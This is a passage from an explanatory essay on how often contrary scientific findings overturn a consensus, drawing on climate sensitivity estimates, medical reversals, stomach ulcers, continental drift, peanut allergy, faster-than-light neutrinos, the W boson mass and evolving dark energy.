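Some studies have also put climate sensitivity higher than the IPCC does. The IPCC mentions a 2016 study of past ice ages that produced a very large estimate. Later researchers found that the estimate was too high because the study hadn't properly accounted for changes in the Earth's orbit and the slow response of ice sheets. Some of the newest climate models had sensitivities above 5°C. Those models generally simulated more warming after the 1970s than actually occurred, and the few that researchers had tested on ancient climates did not match the observed temperatures.

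The most prominent recent challenger is James Hansen, a former director of NASA's climate institute in New York. In *Global warming in the pipeline* (2023), he and his colleagues estimated a sensitivity of 4.8°C, give or take 1.2°C. They took the last ice age to be about 7°C colder than preindustrial times, and compared that cooling with the changes in greenhouse gases and ice sheets that had maintained it. From this they calculated that the planet eventually warms by 1.2°C for each watt per square metre of heating. Doubling carbon dioxide adds about 4 watts per square metre, which gives 4.8°C.

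The result depends directly on how much colder the ice age was. Hansen's team used 7°C, the cold end of the IPCC's range of 5°C to 7°C. With 5°C of cooling, the same calculation gives 3.4°C.

The pattern effect also biases estimates from the last ice age, but in the opposite direction. Ice sheets over North America and Europe cooled the northern oceans in a way that amplified the global cooling, which a change in carbon dioxide alone wouldn't do. Cooper, Armour and colleagues (2024), in *Last Glacial Maximum pattern effects reduce climate sensitivity estimates*, corrected for this and combined the result with the other evidence, which gave a best estimate of 2.9°C and a 66% range of 2.4°C to 3.5°C. Correcting for the pattern effect therefore raised the low estimates from recent warming and lowered the high ones from the ice age, which makes it harder to dismiss the effect as an excuse for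 ignoring low estimates.

In 2025 Hansen's team put sensitivity at about 4.5°C, this time also using recent warming and satellite measurements that show the Earth reflecting less sunlight. They argued that aerosols had offset more greenhouse warming than the IPCC thought. If so, the net heating was smaller than it seemed, and the planet must be more sensitive to have warmed as much as it did. As evidence, they cited a 2020 rule that cut sulphur in ships' fuel, which they estimated had added about 0.5 watts per square metre of heating. Most other estimates are nearer 0.1. The IPCC had also found in 2021 that several models combining high sensitivity with strong aerosol cooling got the timing of past warming wrong. These objections weaken Hansen's argument from ships, but he could still be right about sensitivity, because clouds may be responding strongly to warming for other reasons.

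Gunnar Myhre, one of Otto's co-authors in 2013, has since led a study that tested climate models against data from the same satellites. Myhre and colleagues (2025) looked at trends since 2001 in the sunlight the Earth absorbs and the heat it gives off, and found that models with low sensitivity didn't match them. This is evidence against low values like Lewis's, but not much evidence for values as high as Hansen's. The test also covers only particular models over little more than two decades, and a model can fail it because of its aerosols or its pattern of ocean warming, not just its sensitivity.

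### Was the 2013 change a mistake?

Some scientists questioned the lowered limit almost immediately. In *Challenges in Constraining Climate Sensitivity*, Fasullo (2014) asked whether it should go back up. A year later, Skeptical Science reported on a study that estimated sensitivity at 2.5°C and attributed the lowered limit partly to including the years of slow warming after 1998. That may be true of some of the work the IPCC relied on, but it doesn't explain Otto's estimate, which was slightly higher with data from the 2000s than with data from the whole period since 1970.

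A better criticism is that scientists already knew about the main weakness in the method. Otto's team warned that their formula gave a lower bound for the eventual warming, because slow warming of the oceans at high latitudes could hide processes that would later amplify it. The IPCC likewise noted that in some models the eventual sensitivity was higher than the value inferred from warming so far. Because the studies with low estimates used similar data and nearly the same method, this weakness affected all of them, and their agreement was weaker evidence than it appeared.

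But in 2013 nobody knew how large the error was, and most of the research that explained it came later. IPCC authors could have kept the limit at 2°C only by discounting a respectable set of studies for a problem they couldn't yet measure. Their own guidance warned against staying too close to old estimates. They chose a range wide enough to include the conflicting estimates, and it still contains the whole 2021 range. Several researchers who had worked on the low estimates, including Forster, Hegerl and Knutti, then helped Sherwood produce the higher ones.

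The change in 2013 was therefore a reasonable response to the evidence available, even though the 2007 limit now looks closer to the truth. A reader who had given equal weight to the old best estimate of 3°C and Otto's 2.0°C would have moved to 2.5°C, and by 2021 would have had good reason to move most of the way back.

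## What did the evidence look like when a consensus was overturned?

People who defend contrary papers point to Alfred Wegener, who argued in 1912 that continents move, or to the two Australian doctors who blamed stomach ulcers on bacteria. These cases show that a large majority of experts can be wrong, but not how often that happens, because people remember the dissenters who turned out to be right and forget nearly all the others.

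Suppose 1,000 scientists challenge a consensus and 10 of them are right. If nine of those 10 become famous, along with 10 of the 990 who are wrong, someone who knows only the 19 famous cases would think dissenters are right almost half the time, when the actual rate is 1%.

### How often does medicine reverse itself?

Finding a real rate requires searching a whole literature and counting the failures too. The best count comes from medicine. In *A comprehensive review of randomized clinical trials in three medical journals*, Herrera-Perez, Haslam and colleagues (2019) searched two journals from 2003 to 2017 and a third from 2011 to 2017 for "medical reversals", which are established practices that a randomised trial finds to be no better than doing less or using an older treatment. They found 3,017 randomised trials of medical practices, of which 1,373 tested new practices and 1,644 tested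 established ones. They counted 396 reversals, which is 13% of all the trials but 24% of the trials of established practices, the only ones that could have produced a reversal.

This doesn't mean that a quarter of medicine is wrong. Doctors are more likely to run a trial of a practice they already doubt, and leading journals may prefer trials that overturn a practice. Herrera-Perez and colleagues also used a broad definition of "established", which included any practice in use outside trials, and relied on each trial's authors to say whether its result was negative. A similar count in cancer journals, *The frequency of medical reversals in a cross-sectional analysis*, found 64 reversals among 495 trials of established practices, or 13%.

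The first count comes close to measuring how often contrary studies are right, though neither was designed to. Herrera-Perez and colleagues took 415 trials that had gone against an established practice and looked for a systematic review of each question. They found one for 337 of the trials. The review agreed with the trial in 209 cases (62%), contradicted it in 19 (6%) and was inconclusive in 109 (32%). Some reviews probably included the trial itself, so the agreement isn't fully independent. Still, a contrary result from a randomised trial in a leading medical journal seems to be right much more often than wrong.

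That success rate comes from one of the strongest kinds of study, testing practices that had often never been through a good trial. It would be a mistake to apply it to a reanalysis of temperature records that disputes the cause of global warming.

### Stomach ulcers

In the early 1980s most doctors thought that excess acid caused ulcers in the stomach and duodenum (the first part of the gut after the stomach), and that stress often contributed. They had good evidence that acid mattered, because drugs that reduced it healed ulcers. The ulcers usually came back when patients stopped taking the drugs, so doctors treated them as a chronic disease.

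Robin Warren, a pathologist in Perth, had noticed curved bacteria in stomach samples. He and Barry Marshall, a young physician, then examined 100 consecutive patients who had come for an endoscopy. They reported in *The Lancet* in 1984 that 58 of the 100 had the bacteria, now called *Helicobacter pylori*, including all 13 patients with duodenal ulcers. About half of the other 87 patients had them too. If the bacteria had nothing to do with duodenal ulcers, the chance of finding them in all 13 would be only about 1 in 5,000.

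This was good evidence that the bacteria and ulcers occurred together, but it couldn't show which came first. The bacteria might thrive in a stomach that was already damaged. The evidence also didn't explain why many infected patients had no ulcers. A reader in 1984 should have wanted a trial before concluding that the bacteria caused ulcers.

Marshall drank a culture of the bacteria that year and developed an inflamed stomach, though not an ulcer. This supported one step in the causal chain, from infection to inflammation, in one person. In 1988 he and his colleagues reported on 100 patients with both the infection and a duodenal ulcer. Among patients whose ulcers had healed, 84% relapsed within a year if the bacteria were still there and 21% if treatment had cleared them. But the researchers hadn't randomised patients into those two groups, so patients who cleared the infection might have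 differed in other ways. A 1993 trial in Vienna avoided this problem by giving all patients an acid-reducing drug and randomly assigning them to antibiotics or a placebo. Ulcers came back in 8% of the antibiotic group and 86% of the placebo group.

An expert panel of the US National Institutes of Health recommended antibiotics for infected ulcer patients in 1994, ten years after the *Lancet* paper. The trials took time because each had to follow patients for about a year, and early drug combinations often failed to clear the infection. There was also some stubbornness, though less than the decade of it that popular accounts describe.

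The new theory also explained why the old evidence had misled people. Reducing acid lets an ulcer heal but leaves the infection, so the ulcer returns. A 1954 American study looked for bacteria in stomach samples from more than 1,000 people and found none, probably because its stain showed them poorly.

### Continental drift

Wegener, a German meteorologist, noticed that the coasts of Africa and South America fit together. Fossils of the same land plants and freshwater reptiles turned up on both sides of the Atlantic, rock formations continued from one side to the other, and places now in the tropics once had glaciers. He concluded that the continents had formed a single landmass and drifted apart. Most geologists rejected this, especially in the United States. Dellsén uses their response as an example of experts rejecting a correct theory.

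Wegener's critics had some good reasons to reject continental drift. Wegener suggested that the Earth's rotation and the tides pushed the continents through the ocean floor. The Cambridge geophysicist Harold Jeffreys correctly calculated that these forces were far too weak. Wegener also cited surveys that seemed to show Greenland moving away from Europe by tens of metres a year, when the real figure is about two centimetres. Anyone who checked the parts of his theory that were testable in the 1920s would have found that they failed.

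But Wegener's critics had no good explanation of the fossils either. They mostly supposed that land bridges had once crossed the oceans and then sunk, although gravity measurements suggested that continental rock is too light to sink into the denser rock below. The match between the continents justified treating drift as an open question, but not believing Wegener's account of how it worked. Many geologists wrongly took the failure of that account as a refutation of drift itself.

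A different kind of evidence, magnetism in rocks, changed geologists' minds about continental drift. Some rocks record the direction of the Earth's magnetic field when they form. In the 1950s, British researchers used this to trace the apparent path of the magnetic pole over hundreds of millions of years, and European rocks gave a different path from North American ones. The two paths would roughly match if the Atlantic had once been closed.

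In 1963 Fred Vine and Drummond Matthews made a risky prediction. If new ocean floor forms at mid-ocean ridges and spreads outwards, and the Earth's magnetic field reverses from time to time, the floor should have magnetic stripes in the same order on both sides of a ridge. A survey of a ridge in the South Pacific, published in 1966, showed almost perfectly symmetrical stripes, and their widths matched the dates of reversals that other scientists had worked out from rocks on land. Within two or three years, most specialists accepted that continents move, more than half a century after Wegener's first paper.

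It then became clear why Jeffreys's calculation had misled people. The continents sit on large plates that also carry the ocean floor, so they don't plough through it.

### Peanuts

The consensus that some young children should avoid peanuts was newer and much weaker. In 1998 British government advisers told families with a history of allergy to keep peanuts from children under three, and the American Academy of Pediatrics gave similar advice in 2000. Neither group had a trial of early peanut feeding to rely on, but it seemed sensible to keep a dangerous allergen away from an immature immune system.

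In 2008 a team led by Gideon Lack, a London allergist, compared Jewish schoolchildren in Britain and Israel. Israeli babies commonly ate a peanut snack, while most British babies ate no peanuts. About 1.85% of the British children had a peanut allergy, compared with 0.17% of the Israeli children. The two groups had similar ancestry, which made a genetic explanation for the tenfold gap less likely. But Britain and Israel differ in sunlight, diet and much else, so the survey justified running a trial rather than feeding peanuts to every baby. The American academy withdrew its advice the same year, saying there was too little evidence for it.

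Lack's team had already begun the trial, called LEAP (Learning Early About Peanut Allergy). They recruited 640 babies aged 4 to 11 months with severe eczema, an egg allergy or both, and randomly assigned them to eat peanut regularly or avoid it until age five. They left out babies who reacted strongly to a skin test, because those babies were probably allergic already. The results appeared in 2015.

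| Babies' skin test at the start | Allergic at five, avoided peanut | Allergic at five, ate peanut |
|---|---|---|
| No reaction (530 babies) | 13.7% | 1.9% |
| Mild reaction (98 babies) | 35.3% | 10.6% |
| All | 17.2% | 3.2% |

Early feeding therefore prevented about one allergy for every seven babies. In a follow-up, the children who had eaten peanuts stopped for a year, and most of the protection remained. American guidelines began recommending early peanut for high-risk babies in 2017, so the full reversal took about nine years from the survey. Lack had also proposed a plausible mechanism, in which babies become allergic through traces of peanut on broken skin, while eating peanut builds tolerance. That would explain why babies with eczema are at such high risk, and why keeping peanut out of their food didn't protect them.

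### The neutrinos that seemed to beat light

The three successful challenges began with modest statistical evidence, much weaker than what two failed challenges in physics started with. Physicists usually give the strength of a result in standard deviations (σ), and their customary standard for a discovery is 5σ, which chance would produce about once in 3.5 million tries.

In September 2011 OPERA, an experiment under the Gran Sasso mountain in Italy, reported that neutrinos, very light particles that pass easily through rock, seemed to travel faster than light. The roughly 16,000 neutrinos it detected had travelled 730 km from the CERN laboratory near Geneva and seemed to arrive about 60 billionths of a second earlier than light would have, with a significance of 6σ. Einstein's theory of relativity appears to forbid this, and the OPERA team asked other physicists to look for a mistake.

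One possible mistake was in the statistics, because CERN had sent the particles in long pulses and the team had to match the shapes of thousands of pulses to the arrival times. In the autumn CERN sent very short pulses instead. Only 20 neutrinos registered, but they were again about 60 billionths of a second early. This ruled out that mistake but couldn't reveal a fault in the clock, because both tests used the same one.

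The team found two faults in the clock system that partly cancelled each other. The larger one, a badly connected optical cable, made the neutrinos seem about 73 billionths of a second early. Cosmic-ray particles that had crossed both OPERA and a neighbouring detector confirmed that OPERA's timing was off by this amount from 2008 until late 2011. In March 2012 ICARUS, another detector in the same laboratory, announced that it had timed seven neutrinos from the short pulses and found them travelling at the speed of light, within its margin of error. These seven were better evidence than OPERA's 16,000 because ICARUS had timed them accurately.

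Readers had strong reasons for doubt from the first day. In 1987 astronomers detected neutrinos from an exploding star about 168,000 light years away, a few hours before its light, as they would expect if both travelled at the same speed and the light took longer to escape from the star. At the speed OPERA reported, those neutrinos would have arrived about four years early. (They had much less energy than OPERA's, so a defender could suppose that only energetic neutrinos beat light.)

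By Bayes' rule, the 6σ significance mattered little. Suppose a reader gave faster-than-light neutrinos a probability of 1 in 100,000 and thought 1 in 100 experiments this complicated would have a hidden timing error of about this size. The likelihood ratio then can't exceed about 100, so even a result with no statistical uncertainty would have raised the probability to only about 1 in 1,000.

### The mass of the W boson

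The second case was harder to judge. The Standard Model, the accepted theory of particle physics, precisely predicts the mass of the W boson, a particle that carries the weak nuclear force. In April 2022 a team analysed about 4 million candidate W bosons from CDF, a detector at a collider near Chicago that had closed in 2011. They kept the answer hidden from themselves until they had settled the method, which guards against choosing an analysis for its result. The mass came out about 0.1% above the prediction, a gap of seven standard deviations, which chance would produce less than once in 100 billion tries. Physics World's *W boson mass measurement surprises physicists* (2022) left open whether the result was a fluke, an error or new physics.

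The table gives the measurements and the prediction in MeV, a unit of mass used for particles. They come from the Particle Data Group's review, *Mass and Width of the W Boson* (Grünewald, Gurtu and Kretzschmar, 2026).

| Source | Mass of the W boson (MeV) |
|---|---|
| Standard Model prediction | 80,357 ± 6 |
| LEP experiments | 80,376 ± 33 |
| D0 | 80,383 ± 23 |
| LHCb | 80,354 ± 32 |
| ATLAS | 80,366.5 ± 15.9 |
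| CMS | 80,360.2 ± 9.9 |
| CDF | 80,433.5 ± 9.4 |

The most important check came from CMS, a detector at CERN. Chekhovsky, Hayrapetyan and colleagues (2026) reported the result in *High-precision measurement of the W boson mass with the CMS experiment*. The CMS result is nearly as precise as CDF's and close to the prediction. Experts from all the collider experiments have also put the measurements on a common theoretical basis. In May 2026 they found that the whole set had only a 0.06% probability of being compatible, compared with 96.9% without CDF. The official world average therefore leaves CDF out.

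CDF disagrees with the other measurements as well as with the theory, so there is a reason to leave its number out, even though doing so looks suspicious. The conflict with the other measurements is also the main difficulty in explaining the result with new physics. An undiscovered particle could make the W boson heavier than the Standard Model predicts, but it should do so in every detector. Bozzi and Schott (2025), in *Status of the W boson mass*, note that many papers have attributed CDF's result to new physics and that such explanations have difficulty accounting for the other measurements.

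Nobody has found a fault, such as a loose cable, that explains CDF's value for the mass of the W boson. Physicists can't observe this mass directly, because one of the particles the W boson decays into is a neutrino, which escapes. They simulate what the detector would record for different masses and see which fits best, so an error could come from the simulation or the calibration. CDF's methods gave the right mass for the related Z boson, which is a demanding test of the calibration. Different assumptions about the inside of the proton explain part of the gap. Using common assumptions and a larger margin of error, Bozzi and Schott put CDF's value 4.6σ from the theory and 3.6σ from the other hadron-collider results. They also point out that CDF's own earlier measurement, from a fifth of the data, was lower, and that the two are compatible with a probability of only a few percent. Most of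 that difference comes from W bosons that decay into muons, which may be a clue. The CDF team stands by its value, and CERN Courier's *CDF addresses W-mass doubt* says the team's cross-checks reinforce it.

The best explanation is still an unidentified systematic error at CDF. Readers couldn't have known this in 2022, but they could have known that CDF's result already disagreed with earlier measurements and that settling the matter would require another experiment rather than more data from CDF.

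### Is dark energy changing?

Cosmologists have already overturned one consensus about the expansion of the universe. Until 1998, most expected gravity to be slowing it. Quanta Magazine's *What Makes Up the Cosmos?* (2026) describes a workshop on a possible "missing energy" that at first attracted only a few dozen people. Then two teams reported that supernovae (exploding stars) showed the expansion speeding up, and everyone wanted to come. Other kinds of evidence supported the finding within a few years. The standard model of cosmology now includes dark energy, which pushes space apart and has a constant density.

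Since 2024, several surveys have suggested that the density of dark energy changes. The best known is DESI (the Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument), which maps millions of galaxies. Cosmologists compare three kinds of evidence: the spacing of galaxies, the brightness of supernovae, and the microwave radiation left over from the early universe. Each kind fits constant dark energy on its own, but the three fits imply different amounts of matter. Lahav and Shah (2026) explain in *ΛCDM in a courtroom* that DESI's distances to far-off galaxies are about 2% shorter than the standard model predicts from the microwave radiation, while one set of nearby supernovae looks about 2% too far away. A model in which dark energy has weakened recently can fit all three kinds of evidence.

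DESI's 2025 analysis gave a significance of up to 4.2σ, depending on the supernova sample. Berkeley Lab's *New DESI Results Strengthen Hints That Dark Energy May Evolve* (2025) called the results "hints". After researchers recalibrated the supernovae, the figure fell to between 3.2σ and 3.4σ. *Supernovae Unite* (2026), which combines two large samples into one of 2,884 supernovae, gives 3.3σ. According to Lahav and Shah, a significance of 3.2σ is worth odds of only about 5 to 1 in favour of change, "not something you would bet the house on". A reader who had given changing dark energy a 10% chance should now give it about 36%. (Lahav sits on DESI's executive committee, so he has no obvious motive to play the result down.)

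The data still favor changing dark energy when researchers replace DESI's galaxies, the supernovae or most of the microwave data with an alternative. Abbott, Adamow and colleagues (2026), in *Constraints on Dynamical Dark Energy from Multiple Probes*, used the separate Dark Energy Survey and found a preference of between 2.3σ and 3.2σ when they left out each kind of evidence in turn, including 2.6σ without supernovae. Allowing dark energy to change also removes a conflict over neutrino masses. With constant dark energy, the cosmological data imply that the three types of neutrino have a combined mass below 0.048 electronvolts, but laboratory experiments require at least 0.058.

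George Efstathiou, a Cambridge cosmologist, thinks small systematic errors are the more likely explanation. In *A precise test of the ΛCDM cosmology with baryon acoustic oscillations* (Efstathiou, 2026), he fits DESI's galaxies together with supernovae but without the microwave data. With one supernova sample, the fit favours changing dark energy by 2.0σ. When he removes the sample's 187 nearest supernovae, which came mostly from a different survey, the preference drops to 0.25σ. To rule out this kind of error, astronomers would have to match the brightness of near and distant supernovae to about 1%. He adds that the interpretation of the microwave data depends on how much of the radiation was scattered by gas on its way to us, which is poorly measured. If that share were somewhat higher than most measurements suggest, much of the remaining conflict would disappear.

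*Stable cosmology under flexible covariances* (2026) tested whether the surveys had underestimated their errors, and the preference for change fell only from 3.15σ to 3.07σ. This answers only part of Efstathiou's objection, because the test allowed for larger and more strongly correlated random errors but not for a group of supernovae that all look slightly too bright or too faint.

There is no accepted mechanism either. The best-fitting models imply that dark energy grew denser for billions of years before it began to fade, which the simplest theories don't allow. Specialists remain split. *Dark energy could be fading* (Schilling, 2026) quotes Catherine Heymans, the Astronomer Royal for Scotland, as "very convinced". Efstathiou notes that the DESI team puts the chance of a fluke at only 1 in 50,000, but says, "I'm more confident than that that their interpretation is wrong." The DESI team's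 figure could be right and its interpretation still wrong, because a systematic error isn't a fluke. DESI has finished its main survey, and the first dark energy results from all five years of data should come in 2027, according to UKRI's *DESI completes 3D map of the Universe and continues exploring*.

### Which signs were visible early?

The table compares the six challenges on five signs of a real change.

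| Challenge | Support from a different method | Mechanism | New predictions that came true | Explains the old evidence | Converts among specialists |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ulcers | Yes, treatment trials | Yes, infection damages the lining | Yes, antibiotics prevent relapse | Yes | Most by the mid-1990s |
| Continental drift | Yes, from the 1950s | Wrong at first, sound by the 1960s | Yes, the magnetic stripes | Yes | Most by about 1968 |
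| Peanuts | Yes, a survey and then a trial | Plausible | Yes, LEAP | Largely | Most by 2017 |
| Fast neutrinos | No | None accepted | No | No | Hardly any |
| W boson | No | Many proposed | None so far | No | Few |
| Dark energy | Partly | None accepted | Too early to say | Partly | Some |

P-values would have been a misleading guide to which challenges were right. Marshall and Warren had 13 patients with duodenal ulcers and Wegener had no p-value, while the neutrino and W boson results were among the most significant in recent physics. Physicists can collect enough data to make chance errors tiny. Any surprise that remains is then likely to be either a discovery or a systematic error, and a smaller p-value doesn't help distinguish the two.

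Support from a substantially different method was the most useful early sign. Several French physicists confirmed Blondlot's N-rays, but like him they judged by eye whether a faint light had grown brighter. In 1904 the American physicist Robert Wood secretly removed a vital part of the apparatus during a demonstration, and Blondlot went on reporting the effect.

At first, whether a claim came with a plausible mechanism was a poor guide to whether it was right. Wegener was right about continental drift, though he proposed a bad mechanism for it. Theorists quickly proposed dozens of mechanisms to explain a W boson mass that other experiments don't find. The reversals became convincing when the challengers predicted something their opponents didn't expect, such as symmetrical magnetic stripes on the sea floor. Such predictions take years to test, but a reader can check immediately whether the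 challengers have made any.

People usually understood only afterwards why the old evidence had misled them. Nobody in 1925 could have explained how Jeffreys's calculation could be correct but irrelevant. In the dispute over climate sensitivity, the pattern effect was similarly hard to measure until years after the low estimates appeared. But a reader can ask early why other instruments missed the new effect, and nobody had a good answer for the neutrinos or the W boson. Converts also come late and mostly respond to the other signs, so they add little for a reader who can judge those signs herself, but they are the easiest sign for everyone else to look up.

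Six cases are too few to show how reliable any of these signs is, and hindsight influenced the choice of both the cases and the signs. Waiting for the signs can also delay acceptance of a correct challenge. Someone who refused to believe a challenge until a different kind of evidence supported it would have been right about the neutrinos throughout. But she would not have accepted the bacterial theory of ulcers until about four years after the *Lancet* paper, or continental drift until more than forty years after Wegener proposed it.
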